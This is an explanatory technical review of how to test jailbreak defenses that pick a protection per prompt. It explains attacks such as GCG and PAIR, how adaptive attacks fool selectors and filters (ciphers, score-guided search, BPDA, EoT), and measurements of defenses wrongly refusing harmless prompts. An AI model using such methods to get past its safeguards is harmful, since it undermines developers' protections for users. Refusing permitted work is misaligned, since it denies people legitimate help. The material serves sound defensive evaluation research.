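# Testing jailbreak defenses that choose their response to each prompt

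## Jailbreaks, defenses and the step that chooses between them

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Chat models refuse most plain requests for malware or weapon instructions, so attackers keep the request but change its form, for instance by setting it inside a story, writing it in a cipher, or adding a string of odd characters at the end. A jailbreak defense is anything a developer adds to make such prompts fail. Many defenses treat every prompt alike, for example by putting the same warning before each prompt or running the same filter on each response. An input-dependent defense chooses how to handle each prompt based on the prompt itself. It may rewrite one prompt, leave another unchanged, and send a third to a different model.

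### Counting successful attacks

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attacker gets a harmful answer past the whole defense. The requests usually come from a stored collection, such as the widely used *HarmBench* (2024), which contains 510 distinct harmful behaviors.

The rate counts requests, and an attacker can try the same request many times, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026). If one try succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ independent tries succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. At $p = 0.01$, 392 tries raise this chance to 98%. One published comparison sampled 392 answers per request for one attack method and one for its rival. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave Llama 2, an older open model, 160 stored requests with no jailbreak, sampled 50 answers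 to each at a very random setting, and counted a success on 83% of the requests. This result shows how much of a reported success rate can come from repetition, but it is a poor measure of danger because some of the requests were so mild that answering them would break no reasonable policy.

Testing a defense also requires deciding which answers are harmful. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers and found that 39 used trained classifiers, 35 used a language model as judge, 14 searched for refusal phrases such as apologies, and 13 used people, often in combination. They then ran eight automated evaluators over the same 1,040 answers from two models. The evaluators' success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator found 4.2% for the first model and 5.0% for the second. Two evaluators disagreed about which model was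 weaker. The one that rated the second model weaker had flagged a number of refusals as harmful, mostly replies to requests about bombs or other weapons.

Several studies suggest that automated judges tend to overstate how often attacks succeed. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found this in earlier judges, which gave credit for willing but useless answers. Such answers arise because prompts that get past safety training also tend to make the model less capable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy often fell close to chance on answers produced under attack. However, the labels cover only answers that one judge had already flagged as harmful, so they are poor evidence about ordinary cases or about how much harm judges miss. Changing the underlying judge model may not be enough to fix these errors. *An Empirical Measurement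 of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) tested six evaluation methods that shared one model and found that they still differed substantially in their agreement with people, with the best results coming from the two methods that broke the verdict into smaller questions.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the damage. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The expected measured rate is then

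$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In one example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. An input-dependent defense may cause the same problem within a single test. If one component returns fluent prose and another returns clipped or garbled text, the judge's errors can change whenever the defense switches components.

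### Wrongful refusal

A system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so evaluators also need to measure the share of harmless prompts that the system wrongly refuses. In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama-3.1 model on 30 examples as a comparison for their own defense. The fine-tuned model rejected 98.7% of attacks but let through only 4.4% of harmless prompts. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) counts partial refusals as well as full ones.

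Wrongful refusal and compliance with harmful requests need to be measured separately. Across 21 models, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation between the two rates ($r = -0.03$). One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones.

How often a defense refuses harmless prompts depends heavily on which prompts are tested. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defenses that refused under 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions. On XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts worded to resemble unsafe ones, the same defenses raised refusals by 8 and 16 percentage points over the undefended model. A defense that chooses its response to each prompt is also most likely to choose wrongly on such borderline prompts, so testing it only on ordinary questions would overstate how well it chooses.

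Even a low refusal rate can be a problem in a commercial product. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the filters that the AI company Anthropic built to guard its Claude models. An earlier version refused 0.38% of real traffic, or 3,800 exchanges per million, which the paper lists among the reasons it was hard to deploy. The newer version flags 0.05%, or 500 per million.

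### The selector and its components

An input-dependent defense has two kinds of part. The components are the protections it can apply: a rewriting of the prompt, an adjustment inside the model, a filter, or a whole different model. The selector is the part that reads the prompt, or the model's internal state, and decides which protection applies or how strongly. Write $f_1, \dots, f_K$ for the components, where $f_k(x)$ is the answer that the system gives to prompt $x$ with component $k$ in place, and write $g$ for the selector. The whole system is

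$$S(x) = f_{g(x)}(x).$$

The prompt appears twice on the right-hand side because it determines which component runs and is also the text that component handles. Since the attacker writes $x$, they have some influence over both the choice of component and its input. When a defense treats every prompt alike, $g(x)$ is the same for all $x$, and the attacker has only a single $f$ to target.

Read literally, the formula describes a hard choice, in which exactly one component handles the prompt. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a deployed example. Classifiers check every request, and when they flag certain higher-risk requests, such as one to generate a software exploit, a less capable model answers instead. The checks cover files, search results and stored memory as well as the typed message, so $x$ here means everything the model reads. Anthropic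 acknowledges that the safeguards block some legitimate requests. A system can also switch to a more careful model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that a router would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model that takes longer to answer.

In a weighted mixture, the selector gives each component a weight, and several components can contribute to one answer. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) introduced SemanticSmooth, which assigns each prompt a probability distribution over seven kinds of rewriting. It samples several rewritings from that distribution and takes a majority vote on whether to answer. In the formula, $g(x)$ then becomes a list of weights that add up to one, and $S(x)$ combines the components according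 to those weights.

The remaining form of defense always acts on the same parts of the model but varies how strongly it acts. AttentionSwitch works on attention heads, the units inside a language model that move information between positions in the text. Training picks a small set of heads, which stays the same for every prompt. While the model processes the prompt, the defense multiplies each chosen head's output at each position by a positive number $\alpha$, which it computes from the head's internal state at that position. At $\alpha = 1$ nothing changes, a smaller value weakens the head, and a larger value amplifies it. Obidov and colleagues contrast this with ASGuard, an earlier defense that also rescales selected heads but uses the same scaling factors for every prompt.

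### Kinds of attack and levels of access

A static attack is a prompt fixed before the test begins, usually taken from a stored collection. In a transfer attack, the attacker searches for a prompt that works against one model and then tries it on another. In defense papers, the first model is often the undefended version of the second, so the attacker never runs the search against the defense. An adaptive attack is designed or optimized against the particular defense being tested.

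Researchers disagree about how much adaptation an adaptive attack requires. Ji and colleagues call an attack adaptive when an existing algorithm runs directly against the defended model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, say the attacker should also change the method to counter the defense's design and search extensively. They re-tested 12 published defenses by that standard and reached attack success rates above 90% against most of them, although most had originally reported rates near zero. The stricter standard is more useful for testing an input-dependent defense, because a generic algorithm may shift the selector's choice only by chance. An adaptive attack designed to shift that choice is a selection attack.

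Attackers also differ in what they can see, and Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and internal values and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would change the output. Some black-box attackers see only the model's outputs, including its probabilities for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), while others see only the final text. An evaluator of an input-dependent defense should state the level of access separately for the selector and the model, since an attacker might have the weights of an open model but know the selector only through its effects.

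Evaluations of defenses often use two generic attacks, GCG and PAIR. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) introduced GCG, short for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and searches for a suffix of tokens to put after it. The search minimizes $-\log p(\text{target} \mid \text{prompt})$, where the target is an opening phrase that agrees to the request and repeats it. The objective covers only the start of the reply because a model that has begun by agreeing tends to continue. At each step, the algorithm uses gradients to list promising replacements for every token in the suffix, draws a random batch of single-token swaps from those lists, measures the objective exactly for each, and keeps the best. A common setting is 500 steps of 512 candidates, or about 256,000 evaluations for one request. The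 search needs white-box access, but the suffixes can transfer to other models. Suffixes found on small open models worked up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 2.1% of the time on the 2023 version of Claude.

PAIR, or Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, needs only the text of the target model's replies. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) used a second language model as the attacker. It writes a prompt, the target model replies, and a judge scores the exchange. If the attempt fails, the attacker model uses the prompt, reply and score to write a revision. Chao and colleagues ran 30 such conversations per request, each with at most three rounds, for a maximum of 90 queries. PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests against Vicuna, an open model, with an average of ten queries per success, and on 4% against Llama 2. These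 rates are probably underestimates, because Chao and colleagues chose the judge for its few false alarms, and in their own check it missed 47% of real jailbreaks.

PAIR can run without modification against a complete defense, including its selector. However, a refusal does not show whether the selector recognized the prompt as a jailbreak or the component it chose withstood the attack.

### Why designers want a choice

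Strong defenses tend to make a system less useful for ordinary prompts when it applies them to every prompt. In the SemanticSmooth experiments, undefended Vicuna scored 86.9% on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge model prefers the system's answers to those of a reference model. Summarizing every prompt cut the success rate of PAIR attacks from 100% to 28%, since a summary can drop the fictional setting that made the jailbreak work, but it also lowered the AlpacaEval score to 63.1%. Correcting the spelling of every prompt lowered the score only to 81.9% but let 52% of the attacks through. With a selector choosing the rewritings for each prompt, the system scored 84.4% and let 20% of the attacks through. These were transfer attacks, made against Vicuna without the defense, so nobody had designed them to influence the selector's choice.

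Saving computation is another reason. Cunningham and colleagues describe an intermediate version of Anthropic's filters in which a classifier that needs little computation screens every exchange and passes about 10% of traffic to a more accurate one that needs more. Together with other optimizations, this reduced the computation used by the safeguard by a factor of 5.4. The first classifier can err toward flagging harmless exchanges, because a false alarm leads to a second check and does not by itself cause a refusal. But if it misses a harmful exchange, the second classifier never checks it.

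## Why choosing per prompt can look stronger than it is

Every input-dependent defense shares the weakness of Anthropic's two-stage filter in some form, because a component can only stop the prompts that reach it.

### Which prompts get through

Let $G_k$ be the set of prompts that the selector sends to component $k$. Let $F_k$ be the set of prompts on which component $k$ fails, meaning that they would get a harmful answer if component $k$ handled them. Each prompt goes to exactly one component, so the whole system fails on the set

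$$B=\bigcup_k\,(G_k\cap F_k).$$

Whatever the selector does, this set stays between two limits:

$$\bigcap_k F_k\;\subseteq\; B\;\subseteq\;\bigcup_k F_k.$$

A prompt that defeats every component gets through whichever one handles it, so $B$ contains the left-hand set. Any prompt that gets through has defeated the component that handled it, so $B$ lies within the right-hand set. $B$ equals the left-hand set if the selector is ideal and picks a component that withstands the prompt whenever one exists, and it equals the right-hand set if the selector is the worst possible and picks a failing component whenever one exists. The same limits apply to a defense that varies its strength, if each strength counts as a separate component.

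$B$ is not necessarily smaller than the failure set of a single component. Suppose one prompt defeats only component 1 and another defeats only component 2. A selector that sends each prompt to the component it defeats lets both through, while either component alone would stop one of them. Adapting to the input can also do harm in practice. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine defenses that adjust the image or the image classifier for each input. Four of them made the classifier easier to fool.

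Selection therefore helps only to the extent that $G_k$ and $F_k$ do not overlap under attack. They may hardly overlap on a stored test set, because the selector sends familiar jailbreaks to a strong component. But an attacker who knows about the selector will search for prompts in the overlap, and needs to find them for only one component.

A prompt can get into the overlap by changing the selector's choice or by defeating the component it would have chosen anyway. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured both routes in image classifiers where a small router picks which parts of the network, called experts, process each image. When they trained only the router to resist attack, accuracy on attacked images rose from 0% to 37.64%, but a small ordinary network with similar training reached 47.68%. The router's choices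 did not change on 76.27% of the attacked images, and the classifier still got more than half of those wrong. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports that attacks aimed at the experts cut accuracy below 4% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and that the router was much harder to attack. These experts are parts of a classifier, not safety measures, so the proportions may be quite different for jailbreak defenses. Still, an evaluator should not assume that the selector is always the weak part.

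### Combining weak parts

Even an ideal selector fails on prompts that defeat every component. If such prompts were very rare, a designer might be able to build a strong defense from several weak components. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested this idea on image classifiers in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. They made small changes to images so that the classifier mislabeled them, and measured how large the changes had to be.

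In one experiment, He and colleagues combined three detectors of altered images and rejected an image if any detector flagged it. An attack has to fool all three detectors, so the system's failure set is the left-hand limit above. The average change needed to fool the CIFAR-10 classifier was 0.11 without detectors and 0.18 with all three, which was still too small to see. They suggest that the attacker's task was easy because the detectors tended to fail on the same images. Images made to fool one detector also fooled another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair.

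Designing the parts to complement each other did not help much either. Feature squeezing compares the classifier's predictions on an image with its predictions on simplified copies, and flags the image if they differ too much. One copy has fewer colors, which removes small changes to many pixels, and the other is smoothed, which removes large changes to a few pixels. Its designers had reported 99.74% detection accuracy on handwritten digits against attacks that ignored the defense. He et al. fooled it on every image they tried. Fooling the combination took changes 23.3% larger than fooling color reduction alone on the digits, but smaller changes on CIFAR-10. They also fooled a group of specialist classifiers on every digit they tried. This took changes 81.2% larger than fooling a single classifier, but the altered digits still looked normal.

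Nasr and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for language models. Their adaptive attacks still worked against several detectors stacked together. A selector that runs only one of the available detectors on each prompt can catch no more harmful prompts than a system that runs them all and rejects on any alarm. It can save computation and refuse fewer harmless prompts, but it cannot stop a harmful prompt that every detector misses.

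### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A defense has a strict component that fails on 2% of harmful prompts and a light component that fails on 60%. If the selector sends a share $q$ of harmful prompts to the light component, the attack success rate is

$$q\cdot P(\text{light fails})+(1-q)\cdot P(\text{strict fails}),$$

where each probability refers to the prompts that the component actually receives.

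| Case | Sent to light component | Light component fails | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored test set | 5% | 60% | 4.9% |
| Attacker changes the selector's choice | 80% | 60% | 48.4% |
| The disguise also weakens the attack | 80% | 15% | 12.4% |

Attacks succeed almost ten times as often in the second row as in the first, although both components are just as strong. The light component already accounts for 3.0 of the 4.9 percentage points in the first row, but it handles so few prompts there that its weakness barely shows in the total.

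A defender might try to avoid the problem by choosing a component at random, which would leave the attacker no selector to fool. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when this helps with two image classifiers. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the shares of images on which an attacker can fool each classifier. Let $\rho$ be the share on which the attacker can fool either classifier, but no single change to the image fools both. A random choice beats the better classifier if and only if

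$$\rho>|\eta_1-\eta_2|.$$

When the condition holds, the best policy is an even split, and the attacker's success rate is $\tfrac12(\eta_1+\eta_2-\rho)$. Suppose the 2% and 60% in the example were success rates under attack. Then $\rho$ could be at most 2%, while the two rates differ by 58 points, so always running the strict component would be safer than any random mixture. The only reason to keep the light component is that it treats harmless prompts better, and to use it for those prompts, the defender needs a selector that can tell harmless prompts from harmful ones.

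### Can an attacker fool the selector and keep the request?

The third row of the table contains the best argument for selection. A successful prompt has to look harmless to the selector and still get a harmful answer from the component it reaches. These aims may conflict, because a disguise heavy enough to hide the request from the selector may also hide it from the model, or change it into a request that no longer serves the attacker. $G_k$ and $F_k$ could then both be large but overlap little. In the example, the conflict cuts the attacker's success rate from 48.4% to 12.4%. To return it to the original 4.9%, the disguise would have to reduce the light component's failure rate from 60% to about 5.6%.

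Measurements on one jailbreak defense, JBShield, bear directly on this conflict and are discussed later. Studies of how much jailbreaks damage the answers they obtain provide indirect evidence. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) made models refuse ordinary mathematics and biology questions, jailbroke them, and checked whether the answers were correct. PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt, cut accuracy on mathematics by as much as 92%. Filling the prompt with examples of a model complying barely reduced accuracy. Across the eight attacks, Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often an attack got past the refusals and how much it reduced accuracy. Some disguises do spoil the request, but an attacker can look for one that does not.

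More capable models may weaken the conflict further, although the evidence is mixed. Nikolić and colleagues saw no improvement between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a large improvement across Anthropic's Claude models. The weakest model (Haiku 4.5) lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy across 28 jailbreaks and five sets of science questions, while the strongest (Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking) lost 7.7%. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers attacking real safeguards. The researchers also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

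Zhu and colleagues then tested whether jailbreaks that evade a safeguard more successfully produce worse answers. With the strongest attack they tested against Anthropic's classifiers, accuracy stayed about the same however well a prompt evaded the classifier. This result is the most relevant here because a classifier that decides whether to block an exchange does the same job as a selector. However, these tests used multiple-choice questions. In a preliminary experiment on a longer task, where the model acted as an agent, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average. The conflict between evading a safeguard and getting good answers may therefore still protect against harms that need many steps of work.

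Attackers can also influence routers that choose between a cheap model and an expensive one. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) added short strings to queries, which sent the queries to the expensive model without lowering the quality of the answers. This is easier than jailbreaking because the query is harmless and the expensive model will answer it.

There is also a theoretical reason not to rely on the conflict. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some language models, no prompt filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones if it runs much faster than the model. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, cryptographic messages that take a known amount of computation to open. The attacker locks the harmful request inside a puzzle that the model has enough time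 to open but the filter does not. Ball and colleagues built their model for the proof and acknowledge that its behavior is contrived, so the theorem does not show that filters for current models must fail.

A milder version of the same gap occurs in practice. Zhu and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. To save computation, designers usually make the selector much smaller than the model it protects, so the model could understand a request in cipher that the selector can't read.

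### A light component that is weak on purpose

The low score in the first row of the table can have four causes, and all four may affect a defense at once. One is part of the design, because the light component is meant to leave harmless prompts alone, and a protection that barely changes a harmless prompt usually barely changes an attack.

The SemanticSmooth results fit this pattern. Correcting the spelling damaged ordinary answers less than summarizing did, but it stopped fewer PAIR attacks. Ji and colleagues therefore regard light rewritings as better for harmless prompts. A selector that learns to make this choice improves the system's scores on ordinary work, but also gives the weakest protection against any harmful prompt it misclassifies as harmless.

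Choosing between components need not be dangerous when they are similar. Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, studied image classifiers with a router and found that they resisted attack better than ordinary networks with the same computing cost. The attacks very often changed which experts processed the image, but the experts were similar enough that this did little damage. Puigcerver and colleagues also derived a limit on how sharply the output can change when the input changes slightly. Where the router gives two experts equal weight, the limit includes the term

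$$\tfrac14\,\lVert (f_1(x)-f_2(x))\,(s_1-s_2)\rVert,$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the experts' outputs and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the router's parameters for them. The term is small if the experts agree at that point and large if they differ strongly. A strict and a light component differ strongly by design, so the good results for image classifiers are weak evidence for this kind of defense.

### Training and testing on the same attacks

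A selector can also score well because its designers tested it on the kinds of attack they trained it on. It then sends nearly every test attack to the strict component, so the measured $q$ is far lower than it would be for unfamiliar attacks.

Ji and colleagues trained the SemanticSmooth selector, $\pi_\theta$, to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p_a,\;T\sim\pi_\theta(x')}\big[-\text{JUDGE}(F(T(x')))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_b,\;T\sim\pi_\theta(x)}\big[\text{CORRECT}(F(T(x)))\big].$$

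Here $T$ is the rewriting that the selector samples and $F$ is the language model. JUDGE is $1$ if the model answers and $-1$ if it refuses, and CORRECT is $1$ for a correct answer and $-1$ otherwise. The first average rewards refusals of attacks drawn from a distribution $p_a$, and the second rewards correct answers to harmless prompts drawn from $p_b$. Attacks outside $p_a$ have no effect on the reward, so the selector handles them well only if it happens to generalize to them.

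Selectors that read the model's internal state can generalize very badly. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Probes are small classifiers that take a model's internal values as input. On held-out prompts from the same collections, the probes were over 98% accurate. When trained on one of two other collections of harmful questions and tested on HarmBench, the probes caught between 0% and 30.5% of the requests, depending on the model and the training collection.

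The probes had apparently learned how harmful questions are phrased. Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content with something innocent and kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes flagged most of the altered questions as harmful. Rewording those questions while keeping their innocent meaning brought accuracy back to between 82.7% and 100%. Each probe was trained on only one collection of harmful questions, so more variety might help. But *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) gives some reason for doubt. Its probes were trained on nine jailbreaking methods and tested on a tenth, and their average accuracy was typically under 70% and often worse than guessing.

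Nasr and colleagues argue that this problem is worse in security than elsewhere in machine learning. A model overfitted to familiar cases may still be useful for ordinary work, where most new cases resemble old ones, but attackers look for unfamiliar ones. Nasr and colleagues found that defenses that stopped nearly every attack in public collections were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

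### Attacks made for another model

A transfer attack can give a misleading score even if the selector's training data contained nothing like it. The attacker optimizes the prompt against the undefended model, so the search favors prompts that the model will answer, regardless of which component the selector would choose. Whether the selector chooses the strict or the light component for the finished prompt is therefore a matter of luck.

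Croce and colleagues re-tested several image defenses, and their results show how large the error can be. One of these defenses, AID-purifier, alters each image before classification, using a second network that estimates whether someone has tampered with the image. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on attacked images, so higher is better for the defender.

| Image collection | Classifier alone | With AID-purifier, transfer attack | With AID-purifier, direct attack |
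|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.3% | 56.0% | 43.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.3% | 32.3% | 18.2% |
| SVHN | 10.5% | 62.0% | 29.1% |

On the first two collections, the transfer attack makes a harmful addition look helpful. On SVHN, a collection of house numbers, AID-purifier does seem to help a classifier that was very weak without it, but the transfer attack more than doubles the classifier's apparent accuracy.

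Some transfer tests were weaker still because AutoAttack, a popular attack program, returned the original image whenever it failed to fool the undefended classifier. When that classifier was already fairly robust, most of the images that evaluators then tried on the defended system were unaltered. Croce and colleagues measured 60.9% accuracy for one defense with this program. When every image contained an attempted attack, accuracy fell to 52.2%, slightly below the 53.9% that the classifier scored without the defense.

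### When the search itself fails

An optimizer run directly against the whole defense can still miss weaknesses, because a hard choice between components can stop it from working. A small change to the prompt usually does not change the selector's choice, so the gradient of that choice is zero. At the boundary between two components, the choice jumps and the gradient does not exist. An attack such as GCG, which uses gradients to propose changes to the prompt, therefore gets information about the component currently in use but not about how to reach a weaker one. The search may fail even when prompts on the other side of the boundary would easily succeed. Researchers call this kind of problem obfuscated gradients.

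Warren He and colleagues attacked feature squeezing, which reduces the number of colors in an image by rounding each pixel value. Rounding gives zero gradients for the same reason that a hard choice does, so they ran the optimizer on a copy of the classifier without the rounding step and checked each intermediate image against the real version. Even with the harshest rounding, to pure black and white, they found a successful attack for every digit.

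A selector often computes a score before it makes its choice, and the score can guide a search when the choice cannot. The routers that Shafran and colleagues attacked compute a score $S_\theta(x)$ and compare it with a threshold $\tau$:

$$R(x)=\begin{cases}M_{\text{weak}}(x) & \text{if } S_\theta(x)<\tau,\\ M_{\text{strong}}(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An attacker who sees only which model answered can't tell when a change brings the score closer to $\tau$ without crossing it, but one who sees the score can keep that change and build on it. Nasr and colleagues gave their search the confidence scores of four detectors for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads on a user's behalf. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the detectors and 71% against the fourth.

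Random choices can also cause an optimizer to miss attacks that would work. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), an earlier paper by Dbouk and Shanbhag, examined classifiers that pick one of several networks at random for each image. These classifiers had looked robust against standard gradient attacks, but an attack designed for the random choice broke them. A defense like AttentionSwitch, which varies its strength continuously, should be easier for a gradient-based attack to search. The same optimizer might therefore succeed more often against it than against a defense that chooses between discrete options, even if the two are equally safe.

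## What broken defenses for image classifiers taught

Most of what researchers know about searches that fail in this way comes from defenses for image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Between 2017 and 2022, several teams gathered published defenses against adversarial examples, attacked them again more carefully, and found most of them far weaker than first reported. Carlini, Rando and colleagues counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later work had shown to be ineffective (*AutoAdvExBench*, 2025).

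The attacker in these studies usually has to keep the changes small. A common rule lets the attacker change each pixel by at most $\epsilon = 8/255$ of the full brightness range, which is hard to see. The standard search, projected gradient descent, repeats the step

$$x_{i+1}=\text{Proj}\big(x_i+\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i,y))\big).$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $L$ is a loss that grows as the classifier's prediction gets worse, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Proj moves the image back inside the limit if a step takes it outside. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

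### Fooling a classifier and a detector together

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten methods for detecting altered images, drawn from seven papers. A detector does much the same job as a selector.

Carlini and Wagner began with an attacker who did not know about the detector but used a stronger attack than the original papers had. This alone made six of the ten detectors look much less effective. One detector, which read the classifier's internal values, caught 99% of images from simple attacks. The best version they could train caught 81% of images from the stronger attack and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images.

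Next they gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. Suppose the classifier gives the image a score $Z_i(x)$ for each of $N$ classes, and the detector gives a score $D(x)$ that is positive when it flags the image. Carlini and Wagner combined the two into a single classifier with one extra class for altered images:

$$C_i(x)=\begin{cases}Z_i(x) & \text{if } i\le N,\\ (D(x)+1)\cdot\max_j Z_j(x) & \text{if } i=N+1.\end{cases}$$

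If the detector flags the image, the extra class gets the highest score (provided the best ordinary score is positive). An image that $C$ assigns to an ordinary wrong class has therefore fooled both the classifier and the detector, so an attack on $C$ is a joint attack in the terms used for jailbreak defenses. One detector had caught 98% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it, but the attack on $C$ succeeded every time, and the average change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

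The same construction failed at first against the most resistant of the ten detectors. This detector ran the classifier 30 times with random parts switched off and flagged images whose predictions varied. It still caught 60% of the attacks on the combined classifier, so an evaluator who stopped there would have reported a working defense. Carlini and Wagner found that the scale of the detector's score made the combined objective hard to optimize. They dropped that objective and instead looked for images that many random copies of the classifier would all put in the same wrong class, since the detector would not flag consistent predictions. That attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the changes had to be about five times as large as without the detector, but they were still invisible.

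Five of the ten detectors added no robustness against an informed attacker, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Some had learned quirks of a particular dataset. One picked up faint marks near the edges of handwritten digit images, where ordinary ones are almost always blank, but it could not tell altered images from ordinary ones on CIFAR-10. The probes that learned the phrasing of harmful questions rather than their content had a similar flaw.

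### Obfuscated gradients

Defense papers soon began to include stronger gradient attacks, and many new defenses seemed to survive them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine such defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness against white-box attackers, and none offered a mathematical guarantee. Seven defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six completely and one partially.

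They distinguished three causes. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because a step in the defense is not differentiable or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients change from run to run because the defense makes random choices. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in long computations, where multiplying many factors gives a number too small or too large to use. A jailbreak defense can have more than one of these problems. A hard choice between components shatters the gradient, and sampling the rewritings, as SemanticSmooth does, makes it stochastic.

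The remedy for shattered gradients is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. Suppose a defense processes the image with a step $p$ and then classifies it with $f$, and that $p$ has no useful derivative. The attacker finds a smooth function $h$ that behaves much like $p$. On the forward pass, the attacker runs the real defense and computes $f(p(x))$. On the backward pass, the attacker uses the derivative of $h$ in place of the derivative of $p$:

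$$\nabla_x f(p(x))\;\approx\; J_h(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=p(x)},$$

where $J_h$ is the matrix of derivatives of $h$. Many defenses only clean the image slightly, so that $p(x)\approx x$. The attacker can then take $h(x)=x$, which makes $J_h$ the identity matrix, and simply use the gradient of $f$ at the cleaned image. The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the search may need more steps. Using the stand-in on the forward pass too was much less effective in some cases and useless in others.

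One of the nine defenses, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became six ones followed by four zeros. Its designers reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0% with an attack that used a smooth ramp as the stand-in for the encoding's jumps. The designers had also reported 80% when they combined the encoding with adversarial training, which generates attacks during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. The new attack reduced that to 30%. Adversarial training alone had 47%, so adding the encoding had made the classifier weaker.

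For defenses that make random choices, the remedy is Expectation over Transformation, or EoT. If the defense applies a random transformation $t$ drawn from a distribution $T$, the gradient for one draw shows how to fool that draw only. The attacker instead averages over many draws at every step:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(f(t(x)),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)),y)\big]\approx\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(f(t_j(x)),y).$$

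One defense randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had dismissed an attack that accounted for all the random choices as "computationally impossible", and their own strongest attack reduced accuracy only to 32.8%. EoT reduced it to 0.0%, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

If a defense runs a long loop that pulls each image toward some set of typical images, the attacker can sometimes search only within that set, because the loop should leave those images unchanged. This worked in principle against Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the nearest one that a generative network can produce. In practice, the defense's loop was imprecise and spoiled the attack images. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead and succeeded 45% of the time, the only partial break they counted.

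They also listed checks for whether a search is failing. More computation or a larger limit on changes to the image should never make an attack less successful, and an attacker with no limit should always succeed. Random guessing should not find attacks that a gradient search misses. An attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one without it. The original results for thermometer encoding with adversarial training failed this last check. Attacks made on another model lowered accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack lowered it only to 80%, although an attacker with full access could have used the same transferred images.

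Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of adversarial training below what its designers had claimed, and those designers had already run all of these checks. Careful tests can therefore separate a moderately strong defense from a weak one, at least for images.

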